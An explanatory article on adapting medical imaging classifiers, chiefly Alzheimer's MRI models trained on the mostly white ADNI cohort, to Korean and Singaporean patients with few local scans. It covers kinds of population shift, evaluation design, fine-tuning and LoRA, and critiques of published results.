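# Transferring medical imaging classifiers from one ethnic population to another with limited local data

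## What changes when a classifier meets a new population

A medical imaging classifier takes a scan, such as a brain MRI or a chest X-ray, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Developers train it on scans that doctors have already diagnosed. Many of the large collections of such scans come from North America and Europe, and most of the people in them are white. A hospital in Seoul or Lagos may want to use the classifier on patients who differ from those people in anatomy, age, schooling and stage of disease, and whose scans come from different machines. Accuracy often drops there, and the hospital may have only a few hundred diagnosed scans of its own, or fewer, to improve it.

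Developers train a classifier on scans from one group of patients, the source cohort, and a hospital then wants to use it on another, the target cohort. Population shift is any difference between the two cohorts in the patients, the disease, the images or the way doctors reached the diagnosis. Researchers have studied such shifts most closely in Alzheimer's disease, which shrinks parts of the brain in a pattern visible on MRI.

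### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most imaging classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through many layers of small numerical filters and output a single number between 0 and 1. The numbers in the filters, called weights, usually start out random. During training, a computer runs the network on a scan, compares the output with the known diagnosis (1 for disease, 0 for none), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the errors stop falling. Training amounts to estimating p(y|x), the probability of diagnosis y given image x.

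*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes how developers usually divide their scans into a training set for fitting the weights, a validation set for monitoring progress, and a test set held back until the end. All three normally come from the same pool of patients, so a good test result predicts how the classifier will perform on similar patients but is little guide to its performance on anyone else.

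Bae, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Alzheimer's disease using a convolutional neural network model*, tested how well a classifier transfers between populations. They took 195 people with mild Alzheimer's disease and 195 cognitively normal controls from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American research study, and the same numbers from Seoul National University Bundang Hospital, where every participant was Korean. They trained a network on 156 patients and 156 controls from one cohort, then tested it on the remaining 39 of each and on the other cohort. They repeated this five times with different random splits.

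A classifier marks a person as positive when their score is above a chosen decision threshold. The threshold affects both sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who are marked positive, and specificity, the share of people without the disease who are marked negative. The table gives the average results for the ADNI-trained network, scaled to 100 patients and 100 controls.

| | Tested on ADNI participants | Tested on Korean participants |
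|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, marked positive | 88 | 76 |
| Alzheimer's, missed | 12 | 24 |
| Healthy, marked negative | 91 | 89 |
| Healthy, false alarm | 9 | 11 |

Sensitivity fell from 0.88 on home patients to 0.76 on Korean patients, so the share of patients the network missed doubled. Specificity hardly changed. These averages hide a lot of noise. Each home test set had 39 patients, so one patient changes sensitivity by 2.6 points, and the five home runs ranged from 0.81 to 0.97.

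Lowering the threshold would catch more patients but also cause more false alarms, so sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold chosen. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If every score in a new hospital came out 0.2 too low, sensitivity would fall but the AUC would stay the same, and lowering the threshold by 0.2 would restore sensitivity. In the experiment by Bae and colleagues, the AUC also fell, from 0.94 to 0.88, so the threshold cannot have been the only problem.

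Calibration also matters because doctors read scores as probabilities. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the patients it scores at 0.3 have the disease. It can rank patients very well and still be poorly calibrated.

### Who is in the source data

ADNI began in 2004 to standardise brain scans and other measurements for drug trials, and it shares its data widely. Singhal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Geographic and demographic gaps in publicly available Alzheimer’s disease datasets*, cite a review of 255 studies that applied AI to brain images. About 71% of those studies used ADNI, and no other dataset was used in more than five. The source cohort for the whole field therefore largely has ADNI's make-up.

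Ghosh (2026), in *Predicting Early Stages of Alzheimer's Disease and Identifying Key Biomarkers*, counted 2,143 ADNI participants at their first visit. Of these, 1,922 were white (89.69%), 132 were Black (6.16%) and 47 were Asian (2.19%). ADNI records Hispanic or Latino ethnicity separately, and 100 participants (4.67%) were in that category. Bae and colleagues selected 390 ADNI participants to train a network for use in Korea, and eight of them (2.05%), counting both patients and controls, were Asian.

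The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has recruited a more diverse mix of participants over time. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Clinical Core* (Aisen, Donohue and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first wave was 93.0% white and the third 78.3%. For the fourth wave, ADNI loosened its entry rules and worked with community partners. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative‐4 (ADNI‐4) Engagement Core* (Rivera Mindt, Arentoft and colleagues, 2024) reports that by April 2024, 60% of new clinic participants came from minority groups or had twelve years of schooling or less. A network trained on the earlier waves has still learned from mostly white participants.

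ADNI's skew toward white participants is common. *Quantification of race/ethnicity representation in Alzheimer's disease neuroimaging research in the USA* covers 719 American studies that reported race or ethnicity directly. The median sample was 87.4% non-Hispanic white, compared with 76% of Americans aged 65 and over. The median share of Asian participants was zero, compared with 5% of that age group. Pooling several studies can still leave few Asian participants. *Adapting Machine Learning Diagnostic Models to New Populations* (Wang, Erus and colleagues, 2023) combined five Alzheimer's datasets with 2,095 people in all, of whom 1.34%, or about 28, were Asian.

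### What "race", "ethnicity" and "ancestry" record

These percentages do not measure anything fixed. Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, separate three ideas that medical papers often conflate. Race sorts people by perceived physical differences, a practice with social and political origins. Ethnicity refers to shared culture, such as language, religion, diet and nationality, and may or may not reflect shared descent. Ancestry refers to descent, which researchers can trace through geography, family trees or genes.

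Imaging datasets seldom record ancestry. They usually record a race or ethnicity category, and its accuracy depends on who chose it. ADNI's fourth wave uses participants' own reports. Hospital records are less dependable. *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025) describes clerks who judge a patient's race from surname or appearance, and cites a survey at two New York clinics in which 33% and 22% of patients identified themselves differently from the clinic's database. In one American health survey that Lu and colleagues review, observers agreed with people's own answers for 98% of white and 96% of Black participants, but for only 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. The labels are least accurate for small groups, where accuracy matters most for studying transfer.

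Datasets also differ in how they record race and ethnicity. *Reading Race* (2021), which examined whether networks can recognise a patient's race from X-rays and CT scans, left out Hispanic patients because its source datasets recorded that label differently.

Medical AI studies and datasets often don't report patients' ethnicity. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* found that 84% of 390 clinical AI studies worldwide gave no ethnic breakdown, and even among the American studies 44% gave none. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found ethnicity for only 40 of 192 eye-image datasets from 31 countries. Reporting is even rarer for commercial radiology software. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies and found that 45 stated the racial or ethnic mix. Eight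 of those also gave patient numbers and accuracy for each group.

Researchers fall back on country as a substitute for ethnicity. A cohort from a Korean hospital becomes "Korean", and one from an American hospital becomes "Caucasian" if most of its members are white. The reasons are partly administrative. Lu and colleagues note that Europeans rarely use the term "race" and that paper records in Canada do not routinely include ethnicity. The substitution is nearly exact for the Korean cohort of Bae and colleagues, but it can also be crude. *Global ethnic disparities in cerebral small vessel disease imaging markers*, a meta-analysis of brain-scan studies, has a single "Asian" group that draws on studies from India, Japan, Malaysia and the United States, among other places.

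The greater difficulty is that hospitals in different countries also differ in their scanners, referral habits and diagnostic tests. A study that compares "Koreans" with "Caucasians" by comparing a hospital in Seoul with ADNI also compares all of these.

### The kinds of population shift

It helps to take the bundle apart. A cohort has some distribution of images, p(x), some frequency of disease, p(y), and some relation between the two, p(y|x), which is what the classifier tries to capture. Each kind of shift disturbs a different piece. (Castro and colleagues, whose scheme most of this follows, keep the phrase "population shift" for differences in the patients themselves. Here it covers every kind.)

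Populations differ in anatomy and age. Older people have smaller brains, and Bae and colleagues cite evidence that Asian brains are on average wider and shorter than Caucasian ones. If the images differ but any given image still implies the same probability of disease, then p(x) has changed and p(y|x) has not, which *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines as covariate shift. Castro and colleagues point out that a predictor that is correct in one population is then correct in the other, as long as the training data covered the full range of images. Eight Asian participants may not cover much of that range. Covariate shift also no longer describes the problem if healthy anatomy differs in the regions that the disease attacks, because p(y|x) then changes too. Suppose healthy people in the target cohort have a smaller hippocampus, the memory region that shrinks early in Alzheimer's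 disease. A scan that indicated disease in the source cohort would then be little evidence of disease in the target cohort. *Multi-Racial Normative Data for Lobar and Subcortical Brain Volumes in Old Age* gives this concern some basis. It drew on 1,686 cognitively normal Koreans and 851 white participants from two American-led projects, and raises the possibility that brain-volume norms for one group do not fit the other.

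Wang and colleagues measured such gaps using maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero when two groups have identical distributions. It was 0.17 between men and women and 0.42 between people under 65 and people over 80. Gaps between racial groups were broadly smaller than those between the sexes or age groups. Their data combined brain measurements with clinical, genetic and cognitive variables, so the figures don't describe differences in scans alone.

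Acquisition shift occurs when different scanners produce different images of the same brain, so p(x) changes even if the patients do not. In the study by Bae and colleagues, all the Korean scans came from Philips machines, whereas 49% of the ADNI scans came from Siemens, 30% from GE and 21% from Philips. Castro and colleagues give the example of a network trained on 3-tesla research scans and then used in clinics with 1.5-tesla scanners.

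Under prevalence shift, the disease is more or less common in the target cohort, so p(y) changes, but patients with the disease look as they did before, and so do patients without it. Sensitivity, specificity and AUC stay the same, but the proportion of positive results that are correct changes. The ADNI-trained network had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.89 on Koreans. Half the participants in that study had Alzheimer's disease, so 76 of every 87 positives, or 87%, were correct. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 people have the disease, the same network would produce 76 true positives and 99 false positives, so only 43% of its positives would be correct. The scores also become miscalibrated. A calibrated network trained on equal numbers of patients and controls gives 0.5 to a scan that is equally typical of both, but in that clinic the correct score for the same scan is 0.1. If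 nothing else has shifted, arithmetic can correct the scores without retraining.

Labelling shift means that doctors in the two cohorts would give the same patient different diagnoses, so p(y|x) changes. ADNI classed participants as cognitively normal based on a single memory test with cut-offs that depended on schooling, while the Korean hospital used ten tests and norms adjusted for age, sex and education. Neither cohort required biological proof of Alzheimer's disease, and the clinical diagnosis is often wrong. Aisen and colleagues report that when ADNI added scans for amyloid, the protein whose deposits mark the disease, about a quarter of its participants with mild dementia had little or none. The error rate may itself vary between populations. Bae and colleagues cite studies in which the clinical diagnosis agreed with the pathology for 90% of Caucasians and 34% of Japanese Americans.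 Label errors limit how well a network can perform, and differences in labelling may explain part of a drop in accuracy in a new population. Castro and colleagues see no good remedy other than having experts diagnose some of the cases again.

Cases can also differ in severity, which alters p(x|y), the way the disease looks in those who have it. Bae and colleagues matched their two patient groups on a clinical rating of dementia stage, but the ADNI patients still averaged 23.0 on the Mini-Mental State Examination, a 30-point test of memory and thinking, while the Korean patients averaged 18.4. ADNI's first wave admitted people with dementia only if they scored between 20 and 26, so a Korean patient with the average score would not have qualified. Some of the gap may come from schooling (15.5 years in ADNI against 10.2 in Korea) rather than the disease. Castro and colleagues call a change in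 how a disease appears in the body manifestation shift, and argue that correcting for it requires strong assumptions about the form of the change.

Real transfers mix several kinds of shift. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a skin-disease classifier trained on images from clinics in the United States and tested on images from Australia and New Zealand. The two sets differed in demographics, disease rates, season and equipment. A hospital cannot easily tell the kinds of shift apart from the classifier's output. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that a new scanner can change the scores in much the same way as a rise in disease, and that the standard correction for prevalence gives wrong answers if the scanner was the cause.

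### The comparison that a transfer study needs

Suppose a hospital adapts an imported classifier to its own patients and reports an AUC of 0.90. To judge whether the adaptation was worth doing, it needs two more results. The first is from direct transfer, which means running the source-trained classifier unchanged on the hospital's patients. This is also the classifier's external validation, the test of a finished model on patients from a place or group that supplied none of its training data. The second is from training from scratch, which means training the same network on local cases alone, starting from random weights. Fine-tuning, the intermediate option, starts from the source model's weights and continues training some or all of them on the local cases.

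Comparing fine-tuning with direct transfer shows how much the local cases helped, and comparing it with training from scratch shows how much the source model helped. Fine-tuning can perform worse than training from scratch, which researchers call negative transfer. They can detect it only if they also train a model from scratch on the local cases.

All three versions must be tested on the same target patients, none of whom were used to train the versions or choose between them. Using the same patients matters because some cohorts are harder to classify than others. Bae and colleagues judged that their networks transferred well, and in support they compared each network's results in its home population with its results in the other. That comparison mixes the effect of transfer with any difference in difficulty between the cohorts. On ADNI participants, the ADNI-trained network reached an AUC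 of 0.94 and the Korean-trained network 0.89, a gap of 0.05. On Korean participants, the Korean-trained network reached 0.91 and the ADNI-trained network 0.88, a gap of 0.03. The loss in AUC from training elsewhere was therefore larger for the Korean-trained network than its drop from 0.91 to 0.89 suggests, and smaller for the ADNI-trained network than its drop from 0.94 to 0.88 suggests. Both home figures rest on those small test sets of 39 patients and 39 controls, so neither gap is precise.

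Wang and colleagues came closer to the full design, splitting their data by sex, age, race and study in turn. For each target group they reported results for three models: one trained on another group and used unchanged, one trained on another group together with 10% of the target group's data (so not fine-tuned in the strict sense), and one trained on 80% of the target group alone. Direct transfer usually lowered performance. A neural network trained on people aged 80 and over reached an AUC of 0.825 on people aged 65 and under, while one trained on that younger group reached 0.935. Adding the 10% usually recovered some of the loss, and the resulting model often outperformed the one trained on the target group alone, which had eight times as much target data.

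For Alzheimer's disease, Asian participants were the exception to this pattern. Networks trained on other groups classified them no worse than the network trained on Asian participants did. The most likely reason is that the data included only about 28 Asian people, so the local network had almost nothing to train on. A hospital with a few dozen scans has the same problem, and its locally trained model may be so weak that any imported model looks good in comparison.

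A hospital with limited local data can fine-tune the source model on its own cases, use a model trained on a very broad mix of patients without changing it, train on source and local scans together, or leave the model's weights alone and correct only the probabilities and the decision threshold. Advocates of different approaches disagree about what causes the loss of accuracy, how many local cases are enough, and whether adaptation helps all patients or only improves average performance.

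## The case for fine-tuning on a small local sample

Supporters of fine-tuning argue that very little of what an imaging network has to learn is specific to the local population. They accept that a large network trained from scratch on 200 diagnosed local scans will overfit, meaning it will do very well on those scans and badly on new patients. Such a network has tens of millions of weights, and countless settings of those weights will reproduce the 200 diagnoses exactly, most of them by relying on accidental features of those particular scans.

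The case for fine-tuning on a small local sample depends on how networks process images. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification* (Peng, Liang and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard account: the layers nearest the image respond to corners and textures, the middle layers to blobs and parts, and the last layers to whole shapes. The network can be written as h(f(x)), where the earlier layers, f, turn a scan x into a list of numbers called features, and the last layers, h, turn those features into a score. Alzheimer's disease thins the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, in both Korean and American patients, so an f that detects thinning on American scans should also detect it on Korean ones. How the features add up to a diagnosis may differ between hospitals, for instance because a different amount of thinning is normal for a local 75-year-old. A few hundred local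 cases may be enough to correct h for such differences.

In *Cortical graph neural network for AD and MCI diagnosis and transfer learning*, Wee, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue for fine-tuning dementia classifiers on a small local sample. They compare their network's early layers to a feature detector and its last layers to a "reasoning module" that draws the clinical conclusion.

If the argument is right, a fine-tuned network should outperform both direct transfer and a network trained from scratch, even one given more local cases.

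Some researchers doubt that fine-tuning should leave the early layers unchanged. Peng and colleagues point out that many diseases appear as abnormal textures and blobs, which early and middle layers detect. They therefore remove the last layers and fine-tune the rest. On chest X-rays of COVID-19, their shortened network reached an AUC of 0.861 with about a quarter of the weights, compared with 0.849 for fine-tuning the full network. The gap is about as large as the variation between repeated runs (0.013), so the result is stronger evidence that the last layers are unnecessary on that task than that removing them helps.

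Scanner differences are a separate problem because they change raw brightness and contrast, which the early layers process. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* that adapting only the later layers may leave such distortions uncorrected. A hospital whose patients resemble the source cohort but whose scanner differs may therefore need to retrain the early layers, even though the argument calls for freezing them.

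### The procedure

The developer first divides the local data into training, validation and test sets, and must do so by patient rather than by scan. People in dementia studies often return for repeat scans, and if one visit lands in the training set and the next in the test set, the test partly measures how well the network matches two images of the same brain. For this reason, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Brain MRI Foundation Model Representations Generalize Across Clinical Tasks*, kept all of each participant's ADNI scans in the same set.

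The developer then loads the source network's weights. The output layer can stay if it already predicts the categories the hospital wants. Otherwise, the developer usually replaces it with a new layer that starts with random weights.

Developers then choose which layers to freeze. A frozen layer still processes every scan, but fine-tuning doesn't change its weights. Developers usually freeze layers starting with those closest to the input image, on the argument that these hold the most widely shared features.

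The learning rate needs to come down. During training, the computer changes each weight w by the rule

w ← w − η·g,

where g is the slope of the error with respect to that weight and η is the learning rate. A network with random weights has a long way to travel and needs big steps. A source network should already be close to a good solution, and big steps on a few noisy cases can carry it away from there before the cases have taught it anything useful. Wee and colleagues used an initial rate of 0.001 for training from scratch and 0.0001 for fine-tuning. Will and Sarkodie (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Dataset Size Effects on Fine-Tuning Depth*, used 0.001 when they trained only a new last layer, 0.0001 when they also unfroze the last block of layers, and 0.00005 when they unfroze the last two blocks.

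Learning rates can also differ between layers of the same network. In layer-wise fine-tuning, as Peng and colleagues describe it, the top layer trains at rate η and the other unfrozen layers at η/10. The developer starts with only the top layer and unfreezes one more at a time until the results are good enough. Gradual unfreezing, which Phuntsho and colleagues review, does something similar within a single training run. The developer trains only the last layer for one epoch (one pass through all the training scans), then unfreezes one more layer at each later epoch, working backward.

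A simpler recipe is to train the last layer by itself and then all the layers together. The last layer is trained first because a new output layer makes large errors at the start, and those errors would distort good features if all the layers were training at once. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2024), in *Comparison of fine-tuning strategies for transfer learning in medical image classification*, tested eight strategies on three network designs and five kinds of image, from X-rays to microscope slides. The two-stage recipe brought notable improvements in more than half of their cases, but the best strategy depended on both the network and the type of image.

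Finally, to decide when to stop training, the developer scores the network on the validation patients after each epoch, stops once the score no longer improves, and restores the weights from the best epoch. Training for too long can reduce performance. When Wee and colleagues fine-tuned a network to distinguish normal older people from those with mild cognitive impairment (MCI), a decline in memory or thinking that falls short of dementia, performance on one cohort peaked at 40 epochs and then gradually fell.

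The validation and test patients come from the same small sample as the training patients. A hospital with 200 patients that sets aside 40 for validation and 40 for testing has 120 left for training. It cannot use the same group for both validation and testing, because the developer picks the epoch that scores highest on the validation patients, so that score is partly luck.

### How many weights to retrain

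The choice of which layers to retrain determines how many parameters must be estimated from the local cases. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, summarises each image in 2,048 features. Retraining only its last layer for a yes-or-no diagnosis means fitting 2,048 weights and one constant, compared with about 23.5 million weights for the whole network. Peng and colleagues report that ResNet-50 has 8.55 million weights without its last block, so unfreezing only that block still means retraining nearly two thirds of the network.

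Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adjusts layers at every depth of the network while training few weights. Much of a modern network consists of large square tables of weights, called matrices. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W unchanged and adds a correction, the product of two thin matrices, so the layer uses W + AB. If W is 384 × 384, it has 147,456 weights. With a rank of 4, A is 384 × 4 and B is 4 × 384, so the correction has only 3,072 weights, about 2% as many. Kutlusan and Li (2026) explain in *Medical Image Segmentation* that the rank controls how much the correction can change, and that the developer can add the correction into W after training, so the adapted network runs as fast as before.

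On the simplest view, training fewer weights reduces overfitting but also limits how well the network can adapt features that don't suit the new patients. Several recent experiments can be used to check this. Phuntsho and colleagues compared strategies on 6,163 image patches of lung nodules, which the network classified by malignancy. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models* reports a similar comparison on 3D scans with MedicalNet, a network pretrained on medical volumes. *Classification of cystoid macular edema status from retinal vasculitis fluorescein angiography images* reports on detecting swelling of the central retina in dye photographs of the eye. Will and Sarkodie trained on 128 to 4,186 chest X-rays of children with and without pneumonia. The table gives the AUCs.

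| Task | Last layer only | Last block | Last two blocks | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung nodules | 0.595 | – | – | 0.900 |
| 3D scans, MedicalNet | 0.654 | – | – | 0.899 |
| Retinal swelling | 0.597 | 0.796 | 0.805 | 0.797 |
| Chest X-ray, 128 images | 0.765 | 0.773 | 0.777 | – |
| Chest X-ray, 4,186 images | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.962 | – |

For lung nodules, retraining only the last layer gave a network little better than chance. Retraining the whole network worked far better, though it meant fitting about 350 times as many weights (46.3 million against 131,329). Last-layer training was also weak on retinal images, but retraining the last block as well removed the problem. On chest X-rays, the depth of retraining hardly mattered. Going from 128 training images to 256 raised the AUC by about 0.07 under every strategy, while the gap between the shallowest and deepest strategies at 128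 images was 0.012. A hospital with 128 labelled X-rays would gain much more by labelling another hundred than by choosing carefully which layers to freeze. Will and Sarkodie used one split of the data and few runs, so their smallest differences mean little.

The most likely reason for the contrast is how well the starting features suit the task. The chest X-ray and retinal networks both began with ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, whose features separate pneumonia from healthy lungs quite well but detect retinal swelling rather badly. A classifier transferred between populations starts with more suitable features, because they were learned from the same organ and disease. Wu and colleagues tested something closer to that situation. They pretrained a network called BrainDINO on 6.6 million brain MRI slices without using diagnoses, froze it, and trained a small classifier on top.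 The classifier separated Alzheimer's patients from normal participants with an AUC of 0.798 using 10% of the labelled ADNI training data, and 0.850 using all of it. Three other networks pretrained on brain MRI scored between 0.657 and 0.699 at the 10% level. A frozen network can therefore support a classifier trained on few labels if its features are good, but pretraining on brain scans does not guarantee good features.

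Overfitting also does not closely follow the number of trainable weights. Phuntsho and colleagues compared four fine-tuning strategies, one of which gave each layer its own learning rate, with small steps for the early layers. It fitted the training patches best, with a final training error of 0.048 against 0.130 for ordinary full fine-tuning, but its AUC on validation patches was lower, at 0.826 against 0.900, which is a sign of overfitting. Both strategies were adjusting about 46 million weights by the end of training, so the result also depends on how far the weights move, in which layers and for how long.

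Results for low-rank updates (LoRA) are similar. *Revisiting 2D Foundation Models* found that LoRA, which trained 0.07 to 1.14 million weights, had performance between that of last-layer training and full fine-tuning, which trained about 50 million. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, describes an experiment where LoRA trained 68,100 weights and full fine-tuning trained 62.1 million. LoRA did slightly worse than full fine-tuning with one labelled 3D scan and slightly better with ten or thirty. The review finds no consistent relation between the number of weights updated and performance.

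Researchers still disagree on whether small samples favour LoRA over full fine-tuning. Kutlusan and Li describe a benchmark by Dutt and colleagues on skin lesion photographs, where LoRA overtook full fine-tuning once the training set fell to about 80% of its full size. They also describe a study by Teuber and colleagues, who found that the amount of data did not explain which method did better. In Kutlusan and Li's own experiments on outlining polyps, breast tumours and skin lesions, the kind of image determined how much of the network needed to change. LoRA with 2.7% of the weights equalled or beat full fine-tuning on all five polyp test sets.

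Some very encouraging results about sample size come from segmentation (outlining structures in a scan), but they don't carry over to diagnosis. *A Few Cases Are All You Need* (2026) reports that a LoRA-adapted network for outlining organs stopped improving at about ten annotated cases. In segmentation, an expert labels every point in the scan, so one case supplies a great many labeled examples, whereas in classification it supplies a single yes or no.

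Some diagnostic studies have used comparably few cases. *Building a General SimCLR Self-Supervised Foundation Model Across Neurological Diseases* (2025) took a network pretrained on unlabelled brain MRI and fine-tuned it on ten Alzheimer's patients and ten healthy controls. Its AUC was only 4% below the result with five times as many cases, and it beat networks trained on labelled scans alone. But the study trained each network only once, from one random starting point, and a different draw of twenty patients and controls could give a noticeably different network. Other work described as data-efficient uses far more cases. *Data-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) fine-tuned on 1,504 scans from 407 ADNI participants, more people than many hospitals could label.

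### From ADNI to Singapore

The study by Wee and colleagues is one of the most direct tests of the argument in Alzheimer's disease because it changed the population, whereas most of these experiments changed the task or the type of image.

Their network did not see the MRI scans themselves. Standard software first traced the inner and outer surfaces of the cortex on each scan and measured the distance between them at about 305,000 points. The researchers then aligned every brain to a common template. They treated the points as a graph, a set of nodes with links between neighbours, because two points on facing walls of a fold can be millimetres apart in space and yet far apart along the cortex. An ordinary filter sliding over the image would mix them. A graph filter computes

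y = θ₀T₀(L)x + θ₁T₁(L)x + θ₂T₂(L)x,

where x is the thickness at every point, L is a matrix that records which points are neighbours, and T₀, T₁ and T₂ are fixed polynomials of L that reach progressively further along the surface. Training sets only the three numbers θ₀, θ₁ and θ₂. The network stacked three layers of 8, 16 and 32 such filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 128 units and an output layer.

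The source cohort was ADNI-2, a later wave of the ADNI study, with 3,089 scans from 1,083 mainly Caucasian participants over up to seven visits each. On held-out ADNI-2 participants, the network distinguished normal people from Alzheimer's patients with 85.8% accuracy. It distinguished normal people from those with late MCI, the more impaired of ADNI-2's two MCI groups, with 69.3% accuracy.

Wee and colleagues used a target cohort from an ageing study in Singapore, with 176 normal participants, 128 with moderate MCI, and 43 with Alzheimer's disease. They considered moderate MCI equivalent to ADNI's late MCI. They took the best ADNI-2 network for normal versus late MCI, froze its three graph layers, and retrained the last two layers on Singapore participants at the lower learning rate. For comparison, they trained the same network from scratch on the same people. Each test used a tenth of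 each group, or about 18 normal participants and 13 with MCI.

The fine-tuned network reached its best accuracy, 71.1%, after 60 epochs, with a sensitivity of 73.7% and a specificity of 69.2%, and held that level with further training. The network trained from scratch scored lower on sensitivity and on the combined measures of performance, and its results varied more from epoch to epoch. Steadier results are somewhat useful in practice because a developer with a small validation set can easily stop training at the wrong epoch, and that mistake matters less when performance is stable.

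The result shows that the source network helped, which is half of the case for fine-tuning. It doesn't show whether the Singapore training cases improved the network, because the researchers report no score for the ADNI-2 network applied unchanged to the Singapore participants. The 71.1% is close to the 69.3% that the network achieved on its source population, but this could mean either that fine-tuning recovered performance lost in the transfer or that no performance was lost.

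Having fewer free weights does not explain the gain either, because freezing left most of the network open to change. The three frozen layers have three filter weights for each pair of input and output channels, or 24 + 384 + 1,536 = 1,944 in total. The fully connected layer, which stayed free, would have at least 4,096 weights even if pooling had shrunk the whole brain to a single point, and in practice it has many more. The gain probably came from the starting weights and the smaller training steps.

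### The 43 Alzheimer's patients

Wee and colleagues judged 43 Alzheimer's patients too few to train or fine-tune a network on, so they ran the network they had just fine-tuned on normal and MCI participants on all 43. It classified 38 (88.4%) as impaired. With longer fine-tuning the share rose above 90%, and the paper's abstract reports this as the classification accuracy for normal versus Alzheimer's.

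The 88.4% is a sensitivity rather than an overall accuracy, because all 43 people had the disease, and its margin of error is wide at this sample size. A network that called everybody impaired would have scored 100%, so specificity is also needed to judge the network. Its specificity on normal Singapore participants was 69.2%, meaning that it labelled about 31 of every 100 healthy people "impaired". If the same rates held in a group with equal numbers of Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, the network would classify about 79% of them correctly, (88.4 + 69.2)/2, which is well below what the figure in the abstract suggests.

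The network also had only two outputs, normal and MCI, so the test shows that it usually classified patients with Alzheimer's as MCI rather than normal. A hospital with few patients at one stage of a disease may therefore be able to adapt a network on a more common stage and apply it to the rarer one. But it would have been more informative to run the ADNI-2 network for normal versus Alzheimer's, unchanged, on the 43 patients and the 176 normal participants together.

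### The comparison within one population

Wee and colleagues also transferred their ADNI-2 networks to ADNI-1, ADNI's first wave, to find out how much of any difficulty comes simply from changing cohorts. ADNI-1's participants were mainly Caucasian too, but it used different scanners and protocols. The researchers excluded anyone who had appeared in the training data and fine-tuned the networks in the same way. The results appear below with the Singapore result.

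| Target cohort and task | Scans available | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI-1, normal v. Alzheimer's | 1,619 | 89.4% | 91.4% | 86.5% |
| ADNI-1, MCI v. Alzheimer's | 2,015 | 65.2% | 70.6% | 60.8% |
| ADNI-1, normal v. MCI | 1,871 | 65.0% | 61.9% | 70.1% |
| Singapore, normal v. MCI | 304 | 71.1% | 73.7% | 69.2% |

The abstract's figures of 89.4% for ADNI-1 and more than 90% for Singapore are not comparable, because the first covers healthy people as well as patients and the second covers only patients. The last two rows of the table are comparable, and they show that the fine-tuned network did at least as well in Singapore as in ADNI-1 with about a sixth of the scans. The Singapore task was easier, though, because the patients were more impaired and the healthy participants were younger. On this evidence, transferring the network from a mostly white cohort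 to an Asian one was no harder than transferring it between two waves of the same American study.

Fine-tuning did not always help within ADNI either. For normal versus Alzheimer's, the fine-tuned network stayed above 88% from the fortieth epoch onwards, compared with 81.0% in what appear to be the results of training from scratch on ADNI-1. For normal versus MCI, the corresponding scratch figure is 67.6%, slightly better than the 65.0% from fine-tuning. With well over a thousand target scans, a network benefits less from pretraining.

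### What an advantage over training from scratch can prove

Wee and colleagues conclude that Caucasian and Asian populations share the patterns of brain change that mark MCI and Alzheimer's. They may well be right, but an advantage over training from scratch is weak evidence for this, because features from almost any source can beat random weights when data are short. *Small-Data Deep Learning for Alzheimer-Spectrum Classification from Structural MRI* used frozen features from a network trained on ImageNet photographs, which contain no pattern of Alzheimer's disease, and trained a classifier on a small set of brain scans from OASIS, an American study of ageing. This beat a small network trained from scratch at every diagnostic comparison, with an AUC of 0.745 for normal versus Alzheimer's and 0.748 on a separate OASIS cohort.

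A stronger test of the shared-pattern claim would compare two networks fine-tuned on the same Asian patients, one pretrained on Caucasian patients with dementia and the other on something unrelated. If only the first did well, its features would have to include something specific to dementia. The comparison would also show hospitals whether a dementia classifier from abroad is a better starting point than a freely available network trained on something unrelated.

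In the OASIS study, however, separating normal people from those with MCI came close to chance even with transferred features. MCI changes the brain only slightly, and better starting weights cannot make up for a signal that is barely present in the scans. Wee and colleagues reached at most 71.1% on a comparable task.

### From ADNI to Korea

Lee, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Enhancing Early Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Transfer Learning*, also report their main gain in classifying MCI. Their design is closer to what a hospital needs because it compares fine-tuning with both direct transfer and training from scratch. They used ADNI scans to pretrain a 3D ResNet, a convolutional network that processes the whole brain volume instead of separate slices. Its performance dropped significantly when they applied it directly to a small Korean dataset, but fine-tuning on 30% of the Korean data largely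 reversed the drop. For classifying MCI, the fine-tuned network also did better than the same kind of network trained from scratch on 70% of the Korean data.

Both of the argument's predictions were correct here. Training from scratch was a demanding comparison, since the scratch network had more than twice as many local cases. If the Korean dataset held 300 people, for example, fine-tuning on 90 would have beaten training from scratch on 210. Labelling costs come mostly from specialists' time, so needing less than half as many labelled cases would matter to a hospital even if the two networks had only tied.

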